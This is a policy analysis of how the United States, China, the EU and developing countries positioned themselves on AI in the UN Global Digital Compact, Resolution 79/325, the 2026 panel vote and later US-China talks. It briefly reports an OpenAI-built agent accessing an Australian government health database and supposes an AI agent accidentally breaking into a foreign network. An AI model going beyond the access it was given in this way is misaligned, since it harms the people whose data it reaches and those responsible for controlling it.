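# What the United States, China, the EU and the Global South Sought on AI in the UN Global Digital Compact and Its Follow-up

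## What the Compact says about AI and how the text changed

United Nations member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a two-day leaders' meeting in New York. It is an annex to the Summit's main document, the Pact for the Future, which covers subjects from development finance to Security Council reform. Four of the Compact's five objectives concern internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and data. The fifth concerns artificial intelligence, and in it governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and to help developing countries build AI capacity. The United States, China, the European Union and the developing countries wanted different things from those promises and have argued about them since.

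The General Assembly adopted the Compact as part of resolution 79/1. Governments limited it to the non-military domain, so it does not cover AI in weapons. The Compact is a political agreement rather than a treaty, so "we commit" in the text is a promise that no parliament has to ratify and no court can enforce. Delegations still bargained over single adjectives, because UN officials need a mandate from member states before they can create a body or raise money for one, and because diplomats quote agreed wording in later negotiations.

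Ambassadors from Sweden and Zambia ran the talks and drafted the text as co-facilitators. In a letter of 1 April 2024 (United Nations, 2024), they listed the steps so far: a timetable in December, a list of possible elements in February, two days of informal consultations, and now a complete "zero draft". They presented the draft on 5 April. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, was "encouraged" by it, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024). Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 states that speaks as "the G77 and China" because China usually aligns itself with the bloc's statements.

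To close a negotiation like this one, co-facilitators use a silence procedure. They circulate a text with a deadline, and if no state objects by then, the text counts as agreed. A single objection breaks silence and reopens the talks.

### What governments promised in Objective 5

The AI provisions are in paragraphs 50 to 63 of the United Nations' adopted *Global Digital Compact*. They open with a call for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries have full and equal representation and other stakeholders participate meaningfully. Governments then recognize that the UN has "an important role to play" in AI governance and set themselves four tasks: assess where AI is heading, make national approaches compatible by sharing good practice, help developing countries use and govern AI, and promote transparency and human oversight.

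The Compact provides for two new institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all regions, is to make evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", is to meet alongside existing UN conferences. The Compact contains almost nothing on how either would work. Governments left the panel's size, the choice of its members and the dialogue's agenda to a second negotiation, led by two new co-facilitators, later in the same General Assembly session, which ran until September 2025.

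Most of the remaining paragraphs deal with capacity-building. Governments encourage partnerships to widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They also promise cooperation on data sets and "affordable compute resources" for developing countries, but name no sums. In the last paragraph, they ask UN Secretary-General António Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and to take into account a proposal for a Global Fund on AI from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts he had convened.

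Objective 5 sets no rules for AI developers, places no limits on any kind of system and provides for no inspections. It also omits technology transfer. Governments promise such transfers elsewhere in the Compact, but always "on mutually agreed terms", which allows the owner of a technology to decline.

### From the zero draft to the adopted text

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was the most ambitious version on funding and the work of the panel. The co-facilitators had cut both back by the second revision (Rev 2) of 26 June, and the adopted text reduced them further.

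| | Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | Rev 2, 26 June 2024 | Adopted text, 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | "central" | "critical" | "important" |
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning if necessary | Annual | No schedule |
| Dialogue | Annual meeting of experts | Annual meeting of member states | Governments and all stakeholders, beside existing UN meetings |
| Money | Global fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Global fund, no figure | Request for voluntary financing options |

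"Important" is the weakest of the three adjectives, but the verbs describing the UN's role grew stronger. The role was "supporting" AI governance in April, "enabling and supporting" it in June, and "shaping, enabling and supporting" it in September. Governments can therefore quote the September text to argue either that the UN should lead ("shaping") or that it should stay in the background ("important").

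The panel's early-warning function was gone by Rev 2, and this was probably a bigger loss than the timetable. Experts who report twice a year and can raise an alarm in between can follow a technology as it changes, while a panel with no set date for its assessments could end up summarizing research that is already old. Rev 2 also added a requirement of "balanced geographic representation", which the zero draft lacked and the final text kept. This gave countries with few AI researchers a better claim to seats on the panel than they had in April.

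The dialogue changed more often than anything else. Under the zero draft, it would include experts from civil society, universities, the technical community and companies, together with officials from "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Few governments had such an institute in April 2024, and most of those that did were rich. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* noted that, in a revision between the zero draft and Rev 2, the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance that would meet once a year. Rev 2 restored the dialogue, but among member states, with everyone else supplying "inputs". The final wording includes both member states and the other participants in the dialogue but drops the word "annual". The link between the panel and the dialogue also weakened. Under Rev 2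 the panel's reports "would" inform the dialogue, in the next revision its work "could", and the adopted text omits the sentence.

The zero draft would have established a fund to pay for data sets, computing power to adapt existing models to local data, training, and AI applications for development. Its $100 million was a target, and contributions from governments, companies and foundations would have been voluntary, so no money was guaranteed. The adopted text did not establish the fund, and developing countries had to argue for one from the beginning.

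One change outside these four concerns safety more directly. In the zero draft, effective governance should support "the harmonization of norms, safety standards and risk management". Rev 2 still includes "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". In the adopted text, governments support compatible approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", and that sentence mentions neither safety standards nor risk management. Objective 5 still has a paragraph on AI standards, but it is a call to the organizations that write them.

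The co-facilitators put the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) under silence on 11 July. That version already had the word "important", no reporting schedule, the open dialogue, and financing options in place of a fund. All four points therefore more or less reached their final form within 15 days of Rev 2, before any state could have broken silence on Rev 3. Later changes to the AI paragraphs were small, and those on finance strengthened the text in some ways and weakened it in another. In July governments "invited" the Secretary-General to develop options. By September they "requested" it and had added the reference to a Global Fund, but they had also added the word "voluntary".

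The drafts carry no names, so these changes don't show who asked for what. A phrase may have been dropped because one delegation insisted, because several made a trade, or because the co-facilitators guessed that it would not pass. Statements by delegations are better evidence, though they also need careful reading. The United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records the British delegate saying, in the debate after adoption, that UN mechanisms should "complement, iterate and amplify wider international work". Rev 2 and the adopted text both say that governance will "complement" efforts elsewhere. The match is good evidence that the United Kingdom liked the idea, but not that it wrote the sentence.

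### Broken silence and Russia's amendment

More than ten states broke the silence procedure before the Summit, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation. It does not name the states, but it singles out disputes over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology, which is consistent with how little the AI paragraphs changed after July.

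The last challenge came as the Summit opened, when Russia tabled an amendment to the Pact. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service that covers UN talks, lists Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The amendment would have added a paragraph stating that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. That principle is already in the UN Charter, so the legal effect would have been slight. The United Nations (2024) news service reported that the amendment was also meant to give primacy to deliberation between governments, which would have given less weight to the role of civil society and business. This second aim was relevant to the Compact because nearly all of its AI provisions involve stakeholders other than governments. Russia also objected to the process, which it considered opaque and a breach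 of the equality of states.

The Assembly never voted on the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and Mexico and Cameroon spoke in support. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against. China abstained, as did Algeria, Cuba, Malaysia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and eight others. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's lists of countries that voted against or abstained do not include the United States, the EU's members, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria or South Africa. Since 28 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, each of these countries either supported the motion or did not vote, and support is much more likely for governments that wanted the Pact adopted.

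The vote was on whether to consider a last-minute paragraph on sovereignty, so these numbers don't measure countries' positions on AI. An African motion defeated the proposal, which makes it hard to describe the vote as the West against the rest. China abstained, which let it avoid either siding with Russia or voting against it.

The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus, without a vote. A state that disagrees with a text adopted this way can either join the consensus and record a reservation, or dissociate itself, which leaves it outside the agreement without blocking adoption. Austria recorded a reservation on 7 October 2024 over a paragraph on migration in the Pact's other annex, the Declaration on Future Generations. Russia dissociated itself from both the Pact and the Compact. The Russian state agency TASS reported that the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin,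 cited in particular the provisions on disarmament and on non-governmental organizations in the work of the UN human rights office, neither of which concerns AI. Two days after the adoption, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country dissented from the Pact.

### Resolution 79/325 and the timetable

The second negotiation, on how the panel and the dialogue would work, ended on 26 August 2025. The General Assembly adopted the resulting text, Resolution 79/325, without a vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They assess existing research but make no rules, and they present an annual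 "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report to the Global Dialogue.

The resolution restored some of what the drafters had cut in 2024. It brought back the annual report from Rev 2 and the link between the panel's findings and the dialogue, but not the early-warning function or the fund from the zero draft.

Each dialogue has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who write a summary of the discussion. Unlike a negotiated declaration, the summary does not need every government's agreement. This arrangement was already in the first draft of the resolution, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance published*. Under the same draft, support staff would come from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, so no new agency would be needed.

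The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. A review of the whole Compact will follow. The zero draft proposed a high-level review meeting every two years, starting in the session that ended in September 2026, with each meeting adopting a negotiated declaration. The adopted text provides for a single meeting in the Assembly's 82nd session, expected between October 2027 and August 2028, based on a progress report by the Secretary-General. The President of the Assembly is to appoint co-facilitators during the current session to settle the meeting's format.

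On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". His deadline falls in late November 2027, near the start of the review period. Such oversight goes beyond anything in Objective 5 or Resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General cannot create it himself, so member states would have to open a new negotiation.

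## The United States before and after the change of administration in 2025

The United States joined the consensus on the Compact in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Seventeen months later, under Donald Trump, it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the Scientific Panel promised in the Compact. This was only a partial reversal, because Biden's diplomats had not asked for a panel and had spent much of the negotiation trying to keep the UN from building new institutions.

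### What the Biden administration asked for

The United States sent a written contribution to the Compact before drafting began, and addressed AI in the eighth of its nine themes. It called for a risk-based approach and cited as an example the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Its premise is that a system's risks depend on how people design, deploy and use it. The same model carries different risks when it drafts advertisements than when it decides who gets a welfare payment, so a rule about the model itself would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other.

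Human rights came up in nearly every part of the contribution. The administration wanted the Compact to recognize that AI systems can worsen bias and inequality. Elsewhere it asked all governments to promise not to use data or algorithms for unlawful surveillance and repression. It also insisted that companies, researchers and civil society take part throughout, including after the first consultations, when UN negotiations usually narrow to governments. The argument for including them is that most AI expertise is outside government. Including them also suited the United States, since many of the companies and research groups with that expertise are American.

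The administration warned against duplicating existing work and said some subjects belonged in expert forums, or at the regional or national level. It did not propose a UN body for AI. It preferred the Internet Governance Forum for follow-up, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy without negotiating binding decisions.

The United States took the same position in the consultations of February 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), it opposed a Digital Cooperation Forum, a proposed new meeting to follow up on the Compact. It also wanted any sharing of technology or know-how to be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, while China, Russia, El Salvador, Nepal and Nicaragua wanted support for developing countries to include technology transfer. The adopted Compact includes the phrase "mutually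 agreed terms" and does not create a Digital Cooperation Forum, so the United States got what it wanted on both points. But the G77 and China, the EU, India and Russia had also asked the drafters to build on existing bodies or avoid duplicating them.

Three weeks after those consultations, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In it, governments agreed that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system and that developing countries need help to benefit from the technology. The Biden administration favored this kind of UN action, which set common principles, largely in American vocabulary, and left national governments and existing organizations to apply them without creating a new institution.

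The administration also brought AI to the Security Council. A United Nations notice described a ministerial briefing on AI as a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council in December 2024. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke there about AI's benefits, including new medicines and better disaster forecasts, and its risks, including more destructive cyberattacks and surveillance by repressive governments. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance and mentioned the March resolution, the Assembly's first on AI.

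### How the position hardened

The Trump administration took about eight months to reject global governance of AI outright. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, a nonbinding text from outside the UN. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance at that point.

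In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, the administration supported "likeminded nations working together" on AI but complained that too many such efforts had advocated burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan's actions included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That would be hard to do from outside them, so in July the administration still seemed to expect to compete within these organizations.

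The United States did not force a vote on Resolution 79/325 when the General Assembly adopted it on 26 August. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions statements on the AI text by Iraq, for the G77 and China, and by Denmark, for the EU, but no American explanation of position. The summary can't rule one out, because it is not an official record and does not name every speaker. It does show that the United States could have forced a vote, because it forced one at the same meeting on a routine resolution about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The American delegate called such cooperation duplicative and a distraction from the UN's core mission, and cast the only vote against that resolution.

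Four weeks later, on 24 September, the Security Council held a debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said there that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* reports that he also called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" ideological fixations that endanger progress. The Biden administration had asked for language on inequality and climate change in its contribution to the Compact, so the two administrations differed on the purpose of AI policy as well as on institutions. The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day, and CSIS noted that the United States was absent, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

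In October, American diplomats repeated the policy in the First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. It also offered to work with other countries to foster innovation.

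### The vote of February 2026

In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the AI panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

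The American delegate called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Although she objected to the panel "as currently constituted", changing its members would not answer this objection. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

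These numbers slightly overstate support for the panel, since 72 of the 193 members cast no vote. But they aren't evidence that other members quietly sided with the United States. Ukraine said it supported the panel and had abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close American partners, aligned themselves with an EU statement welcoming the panel. The United States had also not given up on UN bodies in general. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which looks for waste and inefficiency in the UN system.

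A Biden administration would probably have negotiated over the panel's terms and then voted for it, since Biden's officials had accepted the panel in the Compact. Both administrations disliked new UN machinery, wanted to protect incentives to innovate and hoped that other countries would adopt American approaches to AI. To spread those approaches, Biden's officials tried to write the NIST framework into a UN text, while Trump's rely on exports. CSIS describes an executive order of July 2025 intended to spread American AI systems, standards and governance models around the world. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American systems will follow American standards in practice, whatever the UN recommends.

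In 2025, the United States changed its position on whether governments should try to govern AI together. The change of party alone does not explain this shift. CSIS points out that the first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

### The case against the panel and the dialogue

The administration's first argument is about sovereignty. In The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*, a supporter summed up the September 2025 speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. American voters can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they can't remove the UN General Assembly, where the United States has one of 193 votes. The administration also fears the effects of bureaucracy. Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization and stifles innovation,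 and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He seems to have meant that heavy rules favor governments and large firms, which can afford to comply, and so leave fewer people in control of powerful tools.

Nothing in Resolution 79/325 amounts to "centralized control." Neither the panel nor the dialogue can regulate anything, and no government has to accept the co-chairs' summary of the dialogue. If the United States ignored both bodies, American companies would not have to change their software.

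I think this reply defeats the claim of 2025, but it doesn't quite dispose of the worry behind it.

The administration's better argument is that governments borrow from non-binding texts when they write binding rules. The EU modelled its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's, and American companies that sell in Europe now have to work with that definition. If the panel's reports became the standard reference on AI risk, regulators could draw on them in the same way, and China and Russia have a vote on who writes the reports.

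Kratsios's wording moved in this direction in September 2026, when he warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (New York University's Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He also rejected rapid progress as a reason to pause development, according to a Chinese-language news report (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). "Drift" is a more defensible charge than "control", because some governments want to go further. That same week, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI, which the United States did not join them in doing (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). In November, Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight. Still, this drift can't change American law without American consent,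 because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

Worry about rivals is a weak reason for the United States to boycott the UN dialogue, though a boycott is a reasonable way to weaken it. CSIS expects the US absence to make the dialogue matter less in the near term, because the leading AI power is missing, but also to give China more room to lead it. By contrast, the United States helped write the OECD's texts, which is one reason it could accept them.

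The claim about the UN's mandate is the weakest. The UN Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation, and a UN scientific committee has assessed the effects of atomic radiation since the 1950s. The United States led an Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. It also let Resolution 79/325 pass by consensus, less than six months before it told the Assembly that the panel was beyond the UN's powers.

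### Cooperation outside the UN

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov. He said it saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not yet decided how to do so. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva the next month, and nothing in Helberg's remarks before the meeting or Kratsios's after it suggests that the administration had become more favorable to the Dialogue.

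The most developed arrangement so far is with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks on trade and AI in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats. Days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

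The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and said that China had agreed to the term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). More importantly, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

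If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a network in the other, the victim could mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which goes well beyond a hotline. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

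The administration is discussing testing, accidents and human control with its main rival, so it doesn't object to all cooperation. Its objections also extend beyond the UN, since Kratsios's warning about drift covered dialogue "in this forum and in others". The Paris declaration is weaker evidence of this because, although it came from a summit outside the UN, it endorsed the UN's plans for the panel and the dialogue. During Xi's visit in September, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). In Shenzhen he again argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

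A better explanation is that the administration avoids arrangements it cannot control. In a bilateral dialogue, it can refuse any proposal or walk out. No outside experts judge its policies, and no majority can adopt a text for others to quote. It can also keep competing with China, as it did when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

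The US–China channel does not include other countries, however, even close American allies such as Australia. On the day of Kratsios's speech in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The coordination that Helberg described might cover such a case, but in June the administration had not yet decided what form that coordination would take.

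## China and the Group of 77

In the consultations of February 2024, China aligned itself with the G77's joint statement, as it usually does, and also made its own. According to Digital Watch, the G77 and China each called for a leading role for the UN on AI, equal participation by all countries, and capacity-building that includes transfers of technology and knowledge. Only China asked governments to oppose the use of AI to spread disinformation, interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their sovereignty.

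China and the other members of the bloc share the same wording but differ greatly in computing power. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, quote figures from the Scientific Panel's first report showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including Germany, Japan and the poorest members of the G77, share the remaining 10% or so. When the bloc asks for technology transfer, most of its members hope to receive it, while China could supply it.

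### Why the G77 wants AI governed at the UN

A country that buys its AI abroad also gets the developers' decisions, such as which languages a model handles well and which risks are acceptable. Once hospitals and tax offices depend on the system, replacing it is expensive. Many developing countries therefore want a say before the rules are settled. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke calls this a preventive measure against future dependence. He negotiated on AI for the bloc before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

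Oweke compares AI governance with the international rules on tax and debt. Developing countries consider the OECD's deal on taxing multinationals unfair and are now seeking better terms through a UN convention. Indebted countries have set up a borrowers' platform because creditors dominate the system for handling debt. In both cases they are trying to correct rules that others wrote, but they want to help write the rules on AI from the start, and the UN is the only body where every state has a seat.

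The comparison with tax is limited because governments write tax law and can change it, while companies in two countries make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. A majority in the General Assembly can't make those companies share a model or sell a chip. The argument is therefore stronger for rules than for access to technology. A UN process could give Kenya or Nepal some influence over common standards for reporting incidents, but it would bring them computing power only if somebody paid for it.

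Equal participation also requires staff. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. A government that has not worked out what it wants from AI will struggle to defend its interests in a negotiation, even with a guaranteed seat. This is the best reason for the bloc to insist on capacity-building in a text about governance.

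### The 2025 bargaining over Resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation on the panel and the dialogue, where a dispute from the Compact continued. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, reported in April 2025 that developed countries had wanted a multistakeholder approach, while developing countries had wanted governments to decide, with the UN in the central role. The two sides had also disagreed over technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential access to finance.

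The first revision of the draft resolution included an independent committee to help oversee the selection of panel members, and a dialogue fully open to companies, researchers and civil society. The second gave states more control over appointments and limited non-state participants to a single plenary segment, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Both changes moved toward the G77's position, but by 17 June 2025 the G77 and China had said they could not support the draft. They wanted member states to lead, and institutions that would give priority to helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulations. The draft offered a panel to study AI and a meeting to discuss it, which would do little to help governments that lacked the staff to write AI laws.

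The bloc gained more control over the new institutions than practical help. It got a vote on the panel's members, a developing-country co-chair at each dialogue, and a limit of two panel experts per country. The limit is valuable because a panel chosen only for technical reputation could easily have been mostly American and Chinese. But neither the panel nor the dialogue is responsible for helping governments write laws, and there was still no fund.

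China praised the resolution as "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). When the United States forced a vote on the panel's members in February 2026, Uruguay regretted the vote on behalf of the G77 and China. Its delegate recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", the United Nations reported. China separately urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries must be heard.

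The panel's first report, in July 2026, attributed the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as to unequal access, which is close to the bloc's argument. However, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence. Developing countries can cite the report on the causes of the divide, but they will have to make their own case for policies to address it.

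### Who would pay for capacity-building

In July 2025, Guterres answered the Compact's request for financing options by reviving the idea of a fund. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the target in the zero draft.

He sorted countries into five tiers. Most countries in the lowest tier, "AI nascent", have no strategy, few trained people, little usable data and unreliable electricity. Private investors stay away because the likely returns are too low for the risk. The fund would give a group of these countries grants for a minimum of computing power, data, models and skills. Within two to four years they should be able to run pilot projects in areas such as health or farming, and development banks would have more reason to lend to them.

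Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. He cited Unitaid as a precedent, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. Unlike that charge, which governments impose, a platform's donations could stop in a bad year. He also listed bonds backed by donors' future pledges, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI.

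The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's request to the Secretary-General, marks the milestone "completed" because he submitted the report. The fund has moved more slowly. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres promised to consult governments and donors. "Our target is $3 billion," he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, adding that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he was still about to present his recommendations. A year after he proposed the fund, it apparently did not yet exist, and it is unclear whether any government has promised money.

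Help in kind is further along. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. They also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South. Larger sums have been promised, including a $60 billion fund agreed at a 2025 summit on AI in Africa, but Guterres warned that several recent announcements of this kind had no clear source of money.

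Some critics wanted more than funding. Writers at Bot Populi, a digital-justice publication, argued that the Compact's fourth revision included tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power in its principles, but that its commitments did nothing about them. As they read it, developing countries would import models built elsewhere and adapt them with local data. The AI paragraphs changed little between that revision and the adopted text.

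The critics cited a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. It had quality problems in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and two local organizations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, did better in these languages. Yet Meta's release drove investment away from local businesses. A free model may help a clinic that needs a translation today but leave fewer local firms able to build the next model. A UN fund that spent its grants on cloud credits from the largest providers could have the same effect. They wanted public money instead, including revenue from a tax on platforms, and a public research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

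### Disagreement within the Global South

In February 2024 India said the Compact should build on existing bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Internet Governance Forum. Two years later it hosted the New Delhi summit, which Oweke describes as an attempt to put voices from the Global South at the centre of AI governance. India can therefore seek to lead developing countries on AI without going through the G77. Kenya was closer to the bloc and supported a leading role for the UN. It also asked that digital technologies respect fundamental rights throughout their life cycle, and that regular reviews hold governments to their promises. Such reviews are hard to reconcile with China's stress on non-interference, because they would let outsiders judge how a government uses AI at home.

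Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the panel. The UN's meeting summary records no explanation from Paraguay's delegate. The reason may be that Paraguay wanted to strengthen existing institutions, as it had asked in 2024, but India and South Africa had also warned against duplication and neither voted against the panel.

Argentina, whose president had rejected the whole Pact, moved closer to the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined at the same time. Costa Rica had just co-led the talks on Resolution 79/325 and El Salvador was about to co-chair the first Global Dialogue, so a country can evidently join the American initiative and still work for the UN process.

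### The Geneva dialogue of July 2026

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attended, and the United States sent a White House adviser. The four main sessions covered AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Guterres asked for progress on safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

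The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how small groups of countries might pool computing power or agree on common standards, with the UN helping to connect their efforts. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. A small company could then show regulators in several countries the same evidence instead of paying for certification in each, but none of these proposals would bind the United States or China.

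In a later discussion at the Brookings Institution, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. They also pointed out that the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in May 2027. Oweke is more hopeful, because the summaries of both sessions will inform consultations among governments before the Compact's review. Governments could then decide to negotiate a formal outcome or even a treaty, or to close both institutions.

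In June 2025, Global Partners Digital complained that the G77's preference for state control left little room for civil society. That seems a fair description of the bloc's position, but the Geneva dialogue was more open than that position implied. The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and the programme included a multistakeholder plenary. The complaint also doesn't fit every developing country, since Colombia and El Salvador had both defended multistakeholder governance in 2024.

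In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If only governments had taken part, safety would probably have received less attention.

The bloc's worry about multistakeholder forums is reasonable too. Companies can afford to send people to every meeting, and a Bot Populi article warned that elites capture such forums when nobody defines who should be represented. But state control is a poor remedy, because it would exclude Ghana NLP along with Meta. Global Partners Digital asked for funding to help civil society take part, which would address the imbalance more directly.

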